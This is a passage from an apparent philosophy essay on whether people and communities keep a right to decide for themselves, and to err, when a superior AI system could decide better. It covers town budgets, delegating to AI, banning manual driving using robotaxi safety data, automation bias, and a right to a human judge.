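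Stilz might answer that collective self-determination has a special value that individual choices lack. Wellman replies that family life is valuable too, and that neighbours should generally let parents raise their children as they see fit, even when they do it rather badly. But nobody thinks the value of family life gives parents a claim against interference when they abuse a child. He adds that even if all this is mistaken, self-determination would at most shield a state from interference when it wrongs its own citizens, not when it violates the rights of outsiders.

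Stilz (2021) responds in *Reply to My Critics* that the state's right comes from how it reached its decision. Its members have a weighty interest in governing themselves together, and others should respect a legitimate procedure that lets them do so. Her argument therefore does not require individuals to have a similar right. A criminal trial shows how people can be bound to respect a procedure's result even when it is wrong. A woman who saw her neighbour commit a burglary can know that the jury was wrong to acquit him, but she may not imprison him herself for the two years he deserved.

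The reply is less successful against the comparison with families. Stilz can point out that a family has no procedure in which everyone takes part on equal terms. This helps when the victims of an injustice had an equal say in it. But suppose the town adopts the budget that ends care for a few disabled residents. They could vote, but they are so few that they will lose whenever the others prefer lower taxes, and their position is uncomfortably like a child's. If basic justice requires the care, Stilz's own conditions allow the national government to step in. If basic justice does not require it, she has to say that the disabled residents suffer an injustice that nobody outside the town may prevent.

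Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, would reject the first step of her argument. They think choosing the values that AI systems follow needs a political justification only because nobody is certain which values are correct. If we were certain, we could justify imposing them. On this view, a reliable enough machine might make the town's vote unnecessary. The burglary case counts against this view, since the witness is certain and still may not punish her neighbour. One could object that her certainty is private and the rest of the street cannot check it. But then certainty has to be shared before it can legitimise anything, and the town's majority has seen the machine's analysis and voted the other way.

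Øverland and Barry (2011), in *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, deny that democratic societies have such a right. If they had one, others would have a duty not to actively prevent some wrongful policies that a democratic society adopts by democratic procedures. Defenders of the right may exclude the worst policies, such as enslaving a minority, but Øverland and Barry deny that it covers even the rest. Someone who agrees with them can still oppose most interventions, because foreign governments often misread a society and make things worse. A superior AI system would weaken that practical objection, and without a right to do wrong, there might be little reason left to oppose intervention.

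The political theorist Michael Walzer thinks a democratic people may act wrongly in much the same way that it may act stupidly. One can reject the right to act wrongly and keep the right to act stupidly. A community needs only the right to act stupidly to pass a budget that is merely wasteful and leaves it with bad roads and extra debt. Wellman's objections to a right to commit injustice do not count against that right.

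### The resident who voted against

Stilz's argument concerns what a community can claim against people who would overrule it, but the mother who voted for the better budget has a complaint against the community itself. Her children will go to worse schools, and she will help pay off the debt. If the right to err protects authorship, it is odd that it protects a mistake she tried to prevent.

The mother's part in the vote is not a convincing reason to call her an author of the result, since a judge who dissents does not become an author of the majority's opinion by sitting on the court. The judge may still think of the court as hers and resent a minister who tries to overturn a ruling she voted against. Stilz makes room for this attitude by separating a people's joint will to support its institutions from what each individual wants. If the mother shares the town's will to decide its budgets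 by vote, she is an author of its self-government even though she opposes this budget and is not an author of it.

That answers the mother but not her neighbour, who never wanted to belong to the town and would rather let the machine run everything. Blake (2021), in *Unwanted Compatriots*, reads Stilz as requiring the actual consent of the governed. He accuses her of giving a lack of consent great weight when a group wants to secede, but almost none when citizens do not want to share their country with newcomers. Stilz replies that she gives weight only to the wills of "cooperators", roughly people willing to do their part in reasonably just institutions, and that cooperators have a claim against alien rule, which immigrants rarely threaten to impose.

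The neighbour pays his taxes and respects other people's rights, so he seems to be a cooperator. In a passage Wellman quotes, Stilz says that people have standing to reject alien coercion that is not necessary to secure basic justice for others. The town's particular way of repairing its roads is hardly necessary for that. But a single resident cannot have his own road budget, and if he could opt out, so could everyone else. He may have a claim to moderate concessions, such as help with moving away or more say for his part of town. Otherwise the town makes him live under institutions that he does not affirm and that no theory of authorship can count as partly his.

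Another answer appeals to equality instead of authorship. Somebody has to settle the budget, and if the mother could veto it, her judgment would count for more than anyone else's. Under majority rule she has the same say as the people who outvoted her. Steingrüber and Baum raise a difficulty for this answer, since every democratic procedure makes moral assumptions, such as that votes should be free and equal. Someone could reasonably reject these assumptions, and a vote cannot justify the rules of voting. Still, a resident who rejects equal votes has to explain to the others why his own should count for more, which is hard to do.

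Equality explains why the mother should accept the majority's judgment in place of her own, but not obviously why she should accept it in place of the machine's. If an AI system set the budget and no company or official controlled it, the residents would still be equals, because none of them would have a say. In *The labors of justice*, Howard defends the related idea that democracy expresses respect for citizens. He abandons the version in which excluding people from politics insults them by disregarding their interests, and that version would not apply to an AI system that attended to everyone's interests perfectly. Excluding people would have to insult them by treating them as unfit to take part in governing, or as having no need to.

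Under majority rule, the mother can campaign, and if she persuades enough people the town will adopt her budget next year. She would lose that chance if the machine decided, so she has a real reason to tolerate defeat. That reason is much weaker for the disabled residents, who are likely to lose every time, and it doesn't apply to her children, who will have left school before they can vote. So a community's claim to govern itself badly is stronger when the people who lose from its mistakes have a fair chance of winning later, but even then it doesn't mean that they chose what was done to them.

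### Why better decisions do not settle the matter

Joseph Raz would base the mother's duty to pay the new taxes on how well the authority serves her. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) quotes Raz's view that democracy relies for its legitimacy "on its ability to deliver sound decisions" and compares it to Plato's case for rule by experts. If a government gets its authority from making sound decisions, then a system that makes sounder ones should have that authority instead.

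The argument that majorities are hard to beat depends on conditions that may not hold, and in any case we have stipulated that the machine does better than the town. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a large group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each is more likely right than wrong. In a town of 10,001 voters who each have a 52 percent chance of picking the better budget, the majority will pick it more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each has only a 48 percent chance, the majority will pick the worse one just as reliably. Rondel cites David Estlund's point that a shared prejudice can easily make voters do worse than a coin flip. Hélène Landemore has argued that groups with diverse ways of thinking outperform individual experts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) replies that her argument assumes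 everyone has the same basic kind of mind, so it may not hold against a superintelligence.

Raz could also appeal to his independence condition, which Rondel passes over too quickly. It denies authority to a better decider where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. If the budget is such a matter, the machine has no authority over the mother, however good its judgment. But under majority rule other people decided the budget for her, so the condition seems to rule out the majority as well. If she has little interest in deciding the budget herself, both the machine and the majority meet the condition, and the machine does better on the test of sound decisions.

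To avoid this result, a follower of Raz would have to say that deciding together with one's neighbours is a way of deciding for oneself. That may be true, but the outvoted resident disputes exactly this, and Raz's tests do not establish it. The tests can explain why she should obey a competent food inspector, but they cannot by themselves explain why she should obey a majority that is wrong when a better decider is available. Rondel concludes that democratic authority must come partly from the moral quality of the procedure. By definition, few people have expertise, whereas democracy includes everyone and counts them equally.

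### Authority that a community gives

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks three questions about anyone who holds power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are. Good ends answer only the first. A wise and benign dictator uses his power well, but Lazar thinks his subjects have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator. Those who govern need proper authority, which Lazar assumes has to come from the governed through democratic processes. In his view, this authorisation is part of what social equality and self-government consist in, as well as a means to them. When people have authorised the power that governs them and can withdraw that authorisation, they remain one another's equals and govern themselves.

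Lazar gives an example from the pandemic, when contact-tracing apps worked properly only with the Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had built. The two companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar says that even if they weighed privacy against public health correctly, the decision was not theirs to make. An elected government would have had more right to make the same choice, or even a worse one.

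Lazar also thinks authorisation has to be public. Suppose a town appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day, strangers order a man to pick up a crisp packet. They can't show that they have any authority, and Lazar doubts that their order gives the man a reason to do anything. People also need some access to the reasons behind decisions made in their name. Lazar compares a community that relies on opaque systems to someone who lives by his horoscope and happens to do well. He makes the right choices but is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

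The horoscope argument is the weakest of the arguments against a superior AI system, because the town's machine explained its budget in terms the residents could follow. A community that adopted the machine's budget each year because it understood and accepted the reasons would be taking good advice. But even a perfectly clear system needs authorisation. If the national government imposed the budget, it would wrong the residents even though they had received an excellent explanation.

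Lazar allows that a good enough result could justify unauthorised power, though something objectionable would remain. So his argument supports a *pro tanto* duty to let the town decide. Smoother roads wouldn't outweigh that duty, but an AI system's ability to prevent a famine might.

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority, which gives people reasons to act, from coercion, which restricts what they can do. If the bank's software blocked every payment outside the machine's budget, the residents would have no choice, even though they had received no command. As Steingrüber and Baum note, a shopper whose AI assistant refuses a request can often use a different one, but a town has only one budget, and a resident who dislikes it cannot have her roads repaired under another.

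### An adviser that is hard to refuse

A town might keep its vote and only ask an AI for advice. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think even this could undo self-government if the AI were superintelligent. They hold that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals, as when voters elect a government they can later dismiss. But nobody seems qualified to resist a judgment that everyone regards as superintelligent, so the authorisation would become unconditional and respect for an authority would turn into blind deference.

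The argument moves from the claim that residents aren't *qualified* to resist to the claim that they aren't *able* to. Voters dismiss governments for many reasons, and nobody checks their qualifications. The residents could admit that the machine's budget was better and still turn it down because they wanted to run the town themselves. A right to err would be a right to do that. The town in our example has turned down the budget, so its authorisation is still conditional.

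Revel and Pénigaud's account is more plausible as a prediction about politics. A councillor who opposed the machine would have to tell voters that the town should sometimes choose worse roads in order to decide for itself, and few people win elections that way. After twenty years of good advice, the annual vote could become a formality, like a monarch's assent to laws.

How likely this is would depend on the kind of adviser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that superintelligent advisers could differ a good deal in character. Some might flatter their users, and others might encourage them to question their own views. Access could also be narrow or wide. If only the mayor can consult the system, residents have to take her word for what it recommends. If every household has an adviser and the advisers disagree about how much debt is too much, residents will have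 to judge between them. Several advisers that always agreed would put as much pressure on voters as a single adviser would.

Other proposals would give each citizen an AI agent to act for them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that agents could attend local government meetings for residents who lack the time, and present their views. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) goes much further and proposes that each citizen's agent vote on every piece of legislation according to that citizen's preferences. Lavi notes that people already delegate their democratic agency when they elect representatives every few years, so this could bring a society closer to direct democracy.

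In the town, the result would depend on what counts as a preference. If the agents vote for the budget their owners favour, the worse one wins again. If they vote for the one that best serves their owners' goals, the better one wins, although most residents oppose it. In that case the town would live by its commitments without making the decision itself, just as the patient would if her hospital gave her whatever treatment best fitted her values. Revel and Pénigaud add that anybody can see how one person, one vote treats people equally, while hardly anyone can see how a language model turns what people tell it into a decision. They would use such systems to help a community understand what it wants, but not to make binding decisions.

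### Voting to hand over the decision

Suppose the residents are tired of setting budgets and vote, freely and by a large majority, to let the machine do it from now on. If they have a right to govern themselves badly, it is hard to see how anyone could forbid this. A national government that cancelled the vote to protect the town's self-determination would be overruling the town for its own good.

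Communities often delegate like this. In 1998 the British Parliament gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, partly because ministers had been tempted to cut them before elections. The Treasury can still direct the Bank in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can take the power back with an ordinary law. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from American administrative law, which sharply limits government agencies even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts. A town that gave the machine control of its budget on such terms would still be governing itself, in the same sense as a patient who lets a system adjust his doses and can switch it off.

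Delegation is harder to justify when a community tries to make it permanent. A man who hands over his medical decisions to an AI for life binds only himself, but a town's vote to delegate permanently would also bind the residents who opposed it, the people who move there later and the children who grow up there. Even someone who thinks that individuals may sell themselves into slavery can object to a vote that gives up other people's freedom.

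Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next, and he worked out from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the living inherit improvements from the dead and may owe something in return. If one generation borrows to build a harbour, the next can fairly pay part of the debt, because it uses the harbour.

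Madison's reply justifies passing on some burdens, but not the loss of self-government. Later residents can repay a debt and still decide other things, and they can usually amend a constitution that binds them. Germany's Basic Law puts some principles permanently beyond amendment, but democracy is one of them, so the restriction protects the next generation's power to decide. A permanent vote for the machine would take that power away.

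So others should let the town hold its vote and follow the result for as long as the residents want to. If they or their successors change their minds, nobody may hold them to it. The original vote should not make reversal harder, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority to undo what a bare majority decided. It would be better to require a new vote every few years, so that people who have moved in or come of age have a say without having to organise a campaign. The residents would also need to remain able to do the budgeting themselves, so the town would have to pay a finance office to draw up its own budget each year, even though it would usually be worse than the AI's.

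## Decisions that endanger or govern other people

Most of what people choose to do with their own lives puts someone else in a little danger. The heart patient who follows her own plan might faint while driving. A man who lights candles in his flat might burn down the building, and a woman who goes to a concert with a cough might infect someone who later dies. If self-determination never covered an act that could harm another person, it would cover almost nothing. People must therefore keep the right to decide for themselves even when their decisions pose some risk to others, but it is hard to say how much risk, or what kind.

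The size of a risk cannot alone settle whether someone may impose it on others. Suppose a man presses a button once a year for a pleasant thrill, and each press has a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing a stranger. Nobody would think he had a right to do this, although people accept other activities that are about as dangerous. A limit on the risk each person may impose also ignores how risks add up. If a million people each pressed such a button once a year, they would kill about 90 strangers a year, even though nearly all of them would never hurt anyone.

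Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five considerations that engineers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable: informed consent, voluntary acceptance, the balance of benefits against risks, the availability of a safer alternative, and fair distribution of the risks and benefits. The button does badly on all of them. An ambulance on its way to an emergency also endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk, but any of them might need it one day, and a slower ambulance would not do the same job. People seem to lose the claim to decide for themselves when the risk to others is serious and they could avoid it without giving up much that matters. If so, a new technology can end someone's claim by supplying a safer alternative, even if that person is no more dangerous than before.

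Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, turns this thought into the principle that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice once a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and functionally equivalent. By this principle, surgery without anaesthetic became wrong only when ether and chloroform became available in the 1840s. Turner also applies the principle to driving a car by hand.

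### Driving by hand

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) observes that most writers treat driving as a clear example of a permissible risk and would reject any theory of risk that implied nobody may drive. Their view was reasonable while there was no safer way to make the same journeys.

Suppose human drivers kill 8 other people per billion kilometres and automated cars kill 2. A woman who drives 15,000 kilometres a year by hand then adds 6 × 15,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or about 1 in 11,000, to expected deaths each year. Over fifty years, the extra risk is about 1 in 220, so she will probably never kill anyone. But a million drivers like her will cause about 90 deaths a year that automated cars would have prevented.

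Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that the law should forbid her to drive once automated cars are safer for third parties. They think people may have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented. They take public support for drink-driving laws as a sign that people resent any danger beyond what transport requires. A sober human driver, they write, would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". The comparison roughly fits the figures here, since our human driver is four times as deadly as the machine, and the American road safety agency estimates that a driver at the usual legal alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one.

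Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, would also ban hand-driven cars from regular traffic. They argue that the risk each driver imposes is not negligible, and that people accept risks of this size only if they get something in return. A pedestrian benefits from living in a world with buses and delivery vans. But if the woman could make all her journeys in an automated car, the pedestrian gains nothing from the extra danger she creates by choosing to steer.

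One objection to banning human driving is that societies already let people die for convenience. Lower speed limits would save many lives, yet few people think that a driver who keeps to the present limit wrongs anybody. Sparrow and Howard answer that the public will see a speed limiter as taking something away from a car and self-driving as adding something, so it will have less sympathy for people who refuse to let the car drive. This answer only predicts public sympathy, and anyone who loves driving will feel that a ban takes something away. A better answer is that lower limits make everybody's journeys longer, including those of the people they protect, whereas an automated car can make the same journey in about the same time, so people who let it drive give up only the driving itself.

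That is worth more to some drivers than to others. If the purpose of driving is to get somewhere, an automated car is an equivalent substitute. But Sparrow and Howard themselves say that many people exercise agency and express their personality at the wheel. Turner modifies his principle for such cases so that the worse the harm, the less exact the substitute has to be. Ninety deaths a year seem bad enough to outweigh even a great pleasure, although Turner points out that a practice can be wrong without warranting a legal ban.

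Under Raz's independence condition, too, steering looks more like choosing a blood thinner dose than choosing a spouse. Most people care more about where they go, when and with whom. A ban that left those choices to the passenger would take away fairly little. If the company running the cars could refuse to drive people to a demonstration, the ban would take away much more, and people would have a much better reason to resist it.

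Good drivers have the strongest complaint. Sparrow and Howard note that a small group of young or reckless people cause most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. They worry that careful people would be less safe as passengers in such a car, but they expect engineers to solve this soon by building cars that are safer than the best human. A careful driver can make a similar complaint about losing her right to drive. If she would kill only 3 people per billion kilometres, she adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 67,000, and a ban based on the average would punish her for other people's recklessness. If a government could measure her risk reliably, perhaps it should let her keep her licence.

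It could also charge drivers instead of banning them. If we value a life at $10 million, a risk of 1 in 11,000 costs about $900 a year. This charge is easier to defend than a surcharge on the heart patient, because drivers would pay for a danger they impose on others, while her surcharge puts pressure on a choice that mainly affects her. But the money would not compensate the person who dies, and rich drivers could pay it and go on endangering everyone else.

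On the stipulated figures, a ban on driving by hand on ordinary roads would not violate most drivers' right to err, as long as they could afford the alternative and still choose their own destinations. They could keep driving on private tracks, where everyone present has accepted the risk. Sparrow and Howard expect governments to proceed gradually, because the average American car is more than eleven years old. A government might prohibit a manual option in new cars, or forbid people to drive by hand on public roads in cars that can drive themselves.

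### The real safety record

We invented the figures of 8 and 2, though 8 is roughly the American rate for all road deaths. That rate includes drivers who kill only themselves, so it overstates the danger to others. The best independent evidence on automated cars comes from a July 2026 study of Waymo's robotaxis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

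Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, notes a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists, the third parties who matter most here. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, explains that the fleet had grown, the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

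These figures cover crashes and injuries, but our example is about deaths. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so we would expect only three or four deaths if humans drove 271 million miles. That is too few to show whether automated cars have cut the death rate by three quarters, although the injury record makes a large cut likely. The cars have also driven mainly in selected cities, while a national ban would also cover icy mountain roads. Dakota Digital Academy calls a duty to use a self-driving car an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That evidence is accumulating quickly for city streets, but there is very little for icy mountain roads.

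### Judges, doctors and officials

A driver endangers other people while running her own life, while judges, doctors and benefits officers make decisions about other people's lives as their job. If an AI system would sentence, diagnose or assess benefit claims better than they do, it is not obvious that they have a personal right to keep making those decisions.

Professionals who make decisions for others also have something to lose if they must defer to an AI. Waldron lists occupation among the choices by which people settle who they are, and a surgeon who has spent thirty years learning when to operate would lose much of what makes the work hers if a hospital told her to follow the system every time. Some professions also have legal protections that look much like a right to err. A minister may not order a judge to change a ruling, even a wrong one, and a litigant harmed by the judge's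 mistake can usually appeal but cannot sue her.

Protections for judicial independence exist mainly for the sake of defendants, because judges who don't fear ministers give fairer trials. If a judge held her independence for her own benefit, she could waive it by agreeing to rule as a minister wishes, but she cannot. Her interest in a satisfying career may give her a claim to retraining or a different job, but it doesn't entitle her to rely on her own judgment over an AI's when doing so keeps a man in prison for two extra years.

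Two narrower claims survive this argument, one of which is a claim of conscience. A doctor who believes the system's plan will harm her patient may refuse to carry it out, just as she may refuse to take part in an execution. But this entitles her only to step aside and let someone else treat the patient, not to impose her own plan.

An elected official may have a claim that she holds on behalf of her community. If the national government replaced a town's mayor with a machine that ran the town better, the mayor could object that the town had the right to choose who ran it. But if the residents themselves told her to follow the machine, she would have no claim left to set against theirs.

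### Does deference damage the person who defers?

Role-holders would have more at stake if relying on a machine damaged their own autonomy. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that it can. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output despite evidence against it. In the weak form, people do not look at the evidence. For example, in a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75 percent did so, while 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

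In the strong form, people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. In one experiment, 28 pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. They abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. Switching improved 29 of those estimates and worsened 38.

Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long history of smoking. He thinks it is probably not benign, but sends the patient home because an AI system classified it as benign. He is acting against his own belief, so they think he is not governing himself. They add that someone who keeps trusting a system however often it errs may no longer be exercising his ability to revise his beliefs. Workplaces can make this worse by treating the system's output as the default and requiring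 workers to justify every departure from it, until the workers stop seeing themselves as competent to decide.

They concede that their point about acting against one's belief applies only to an operator who is confident in his own assessment, and that one bad output need not undermine anyone's general trust in a system. They also accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check.

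The last concession covers much of the case we have been assuming. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its abilities warrant. If the system reads scans better than the radiologist, including the scans they disagree about, he does not overtrust it by following it. He also doesn't have to contradict himself, because he can believe both that irregular edges usually mean cancer and that a system which has analysed the same edges and is more often right has probably found something he missed. On Enoch's view, he should respond to a better mathematician in the same way.

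The argument is much stronger when the operator has a specific reason to distrust the system in the case before him. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income will probably repay. He knows the system was trained on data that included too few people with such incomes, but he accepts its high-risk label anyway. The officer may well judge this case better than the system. The reason he should use his own judgment is that the applicant deserves a fair assessment.

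The worry about workplaces is also more convincing, since a radiologist could lose confidence in himself while working with an excellent system. That would be a real loss, and his employer may owe him practice or more varied work. But he cannot ask patients to accept worse readings of their scans to protect his confidence.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that a person who makes high-stakes decisions about others has a duty to be able to justify them by reasons that bear on the case, and that a system's good record is not enough by itself. This seems too strict for medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs that proved effective in trials without knowing how they work. It is more plausible for a judge, because a defendant may reasonably want to know what he did to deserve his sentence. In either case the decision-maker owes the duty to the person he decides about, so if the argument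 succeeds, it supports a claim that belongs to the patient or the defendant.

### A human decision or a better one

In the Oxford white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas propose a human right to a human decision. The right would cover some decisions that seriously affect people's rights, duties or basic interests, such as hiring, criminal sentencing, welfare benefits and priority for medical treatment. Under their proposal, AI should not make some of these decisions at all. AI systems could make others, but the person affected could opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards.

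The law already contains versions of this right. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces it to a 1978 French statute. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, with exceptions for contracts, national legislation and consent. China's 2021 law on personal information contains a similar right.

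Ober and Tasioulas argue partly from outcomes, warning that AI systems may be biased and human judges may lose their skills. They recognise that these arguments depend on how good the systems are, and they rest their main case on the process of deciding. Tasioulas opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with Plato's contrast between two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribing without listening or explaining and then rushing off to the next patient. The other treats free people, learns from them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree. Even if both prescribed the same medicine, most of us would want the second doctor.

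Ober and Tasioulas argue that the process in court should have three qualities. First, a litigant should get an explanation that gives the real cause of the decision. Lex Machina, for example, predicts the results of patent cases about as well as top lawyers do, but it relies partly on the names of the judge and the parties, which could never justify a ruling. Second, someone should be able to answer for the decision, and the people who chose to install a machine answer only remotely for each of its rulings. Third, there should be solidarity between the judge and the person judged. A judge who shows mercy to a man with an abusive childhood can recognise that she might have ended up in his place, which gives her sentence a meaning that the same sentence from a machine would lack.

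Solidarity is the most important of these if the AI decides better. A good enough system might give its true reasons, and a future one might even be conscious and rationally autonomous, though Ober and Tasioulas think this far-fetched. They hold that solidarity would still be missing, because the system would not share the human condition. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Tasioulas draws a comparison with the right to trial by jury, which people support even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts.

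The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected the right to a human decision in 2020 and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, takes up the argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Huq finds that the usual reasons for preferring human decisions are actually reasons for preferring good ones. Human minds are opaque too, and officials often act without giving reasons, for example when the police stop someone in the street. If a machine is biased, we should correct it instead of handing the case to a person whose biases are harder to remove.

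Huq's most interesting reply is that a machine might treat people with more dignity than a human would. In a crowded benefits office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may hear a person's failings in public, judge him in a few minutes and take a dislike to him. A machine need not do any of this. Huq suspects that the demand for human review is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children will not share it. Delay matters too. Ober and Tasioulas themselves cite a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and many of those litigants might gladly give up solidarity for a correct ruling this year.

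Huq is right that human decisions do not reliably show solidarity, as Plato's slave doctor illustrates. But it does not follow that a person who wants a human judge should have to accept a machine. Some people would find being judged by a machine humiliating and others would find it a relief, which is a reason to let each of them choose. This supports the opt-out Ober and Tasioulas describe and counts against a ban on automated decisions, which would force a human judge on a defendant who wanted the more accurate machine.

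### When nobody is sure what "better" means

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) thinks both sides have overlooked *normative uncertainty*, uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. Even if a self-driving car could calculate exactly whom it would injure by swerving, its designers might still not know whether it should.

Even good judges sometimes write opinions that do not give their real reasons, which weakens the argument from explanation. Suppose a judge is unsure which of two legal theories is correct, but both favour the plaintiff. She may rule for the plaintiff because the theories agree, and write an opinion that relies on only one of them. She has done nothing dishonest or irrational. If we accept this from good human judges, we cannot reject machines merely because their explanations do not match how they reached their decisions.

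Cox argues against Huq and Coglianese that a right to a better decision is little comfort when nobody knows what would make a decision better. The usual response is to choose the most plausible standard and build a machine that applies it. Cox gives two simple cases in which this goes wrong.

In the first case, the more plausible theory permits a ruling for either side, while its rival requires a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows only the more plausible theory might rule for the defendant, even though a ruling for the plaintiff would be correct on both theories.

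In the second case, a landlord wants to evict a family, and a judge is 90 percent confident in a theory that permits it. If that theory is right, letting the family stay would be a minor mistake, but if the rival theory, in which she has 10 percent confidence, is right, evicting them would be a terrible one. A machine built on the theory she favours would evict them, though it may be wiser to accept a likely small mistake to avoid an unlikely but enormous one. Cox does not claim to know how to weigh the two in general, because there may be no common scale for comparing mistakes across rival theories.

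For the patient and the town, we could say that the AI decides better by their own standards. Sentencing has no such standard, because neither the judge's values nor the defendant's determine what punishment he deserves. We could stipulate that the AI has found the correct theory of punishment, but nobody in the courtroom could tell that it had.

However, uncertainty about values does not always favour human deciders. It hardly matters when the question is whether a lump is malignant or whether an applicant's income is below the limit for a benefit, so a right to a better decision makes good sense in such cases. Cox's cases are also aimed at machines with a single fixed standard. A system that applied several theories and showed the judge where they conflict might help her with her uncertainty, and Cox thinks this could be one of the best uses of AI in courts.

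She would therefore ask about *scope of choice*, meaning how much to settle at once, rather than who decides better. A diner who orders a set menu settles the whole dinner at once instead of choosing each course separately. When designers choose the objective of a machine built in the usual way, they settle thousands of cases, whereas a human judge can change her mind when an unusual defendant appears. A broad scope suits driving, since nobody has time to think about ethics when a squirrel runs into the road. Deciding one case at a time is often better when the values are in doubt and there is time to reflect.

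### Accepting a worse decision

In the cases so far, the person affected has had no say in who decides. Suppose a machine wrongly convicts 1 in 200 innocent defendants and human judges 1 in 100. An innocent man who knows both figures still asks for a human judge, because he wants to face someone who could have been in his position.

He has doubled his own risk of being wrongly imprisoned, and he can't defend that choice by appealing to a right to a better decision, because he already accepts that the machine is better. His claim is now much like the heart patient's. He wants to choose who will judge him, which is an important decision about his own life, and he is willing to accept the added risk. When the affected person chooses a less accurate human, the right to a human decision is a right to err that belongs to the person judged. The judge gains no claim of her own, since she decides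 only because he asked her to.

A defendant who chooses a human judge must genuinely accept the risk of the judge's mistakes. He has no real choice if the machine would hear his case tomorrow but he would have to wait five years in a cell for a human judge. He also needs to know how often each makes mistakes. If he asks for a human judge because he wrongly thinks that humans make fewer mistakes, he has not accepted that risk, although he may keep his claim to a human judge if someone has shown him the evidence and he still does not believe it.

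A defendant who prefers a human judge to an AI can accept the risk of error only for himself. If human judges acquit more guilty people, some of those released will hurt others who had no say in the choice. American federal courts let a defendant give up a jury and face a judge alone only if the prosecution and the court agree, which makes sense if other people have a stake in who decides. The public can choose to accept this kind of risk, as it does when it keeps juries, but the defendant cannot accept it for the public. A claim for a disability benefit is simpler. The applicant bears most of the loss if a human officer wrongly rejects the claim, and taxpayers share a small loss if the officer wrongly approves it, so the applicant's preference for a human can count for a good deal.

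A person's preference for a human decision-maker counts for much less when people compete for the same thing. Suppose five patients need a kidney and one of them insists that a human doctor decide who gets it, even though she is worse than an AI at judging who would benefit most. The doctor cannot decide about him without also deciding about the other four, including any who are too ill to say what they want. If she chooses badly, one of those four may die because of a preference he did not share.

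## Wars begun by honest mistake

When a democracy decides to attack another country, the people it attacks have no vote, whereas the five patients who need a kidney at least share a health service and can vote to change how it allocates organs.

Suppose a democracy sees its neighbour gathering troops near their common border. Parliament debates for two weeks, hears from members who think the troops are only on exercise, and votes to strike first. Those members are right, but by the time anyone finds out, the war has killed several thousand of the neighbour's soldiers and civilians. The parliament followed a fair procedure and meant to fight only if it had to, but it is hard to see how that could change what anyone was permitted to do to people who had threatened nobody.

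Philosophers have mostly discussed this by asking whether a soldier ordered to fight in an unjust war may obey, and whether he must. Michael Walzer gives the traditional answer, that a soldier who follows the rules of war does no wrong by fighting, whatever the war is for. He applies this even to Erwin Rommel, who fought for Hitler but apparently followed those rules. Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre reply that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust attack are innocent in the same sense as civilians. They have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and a foreign government's order cannot take it away.

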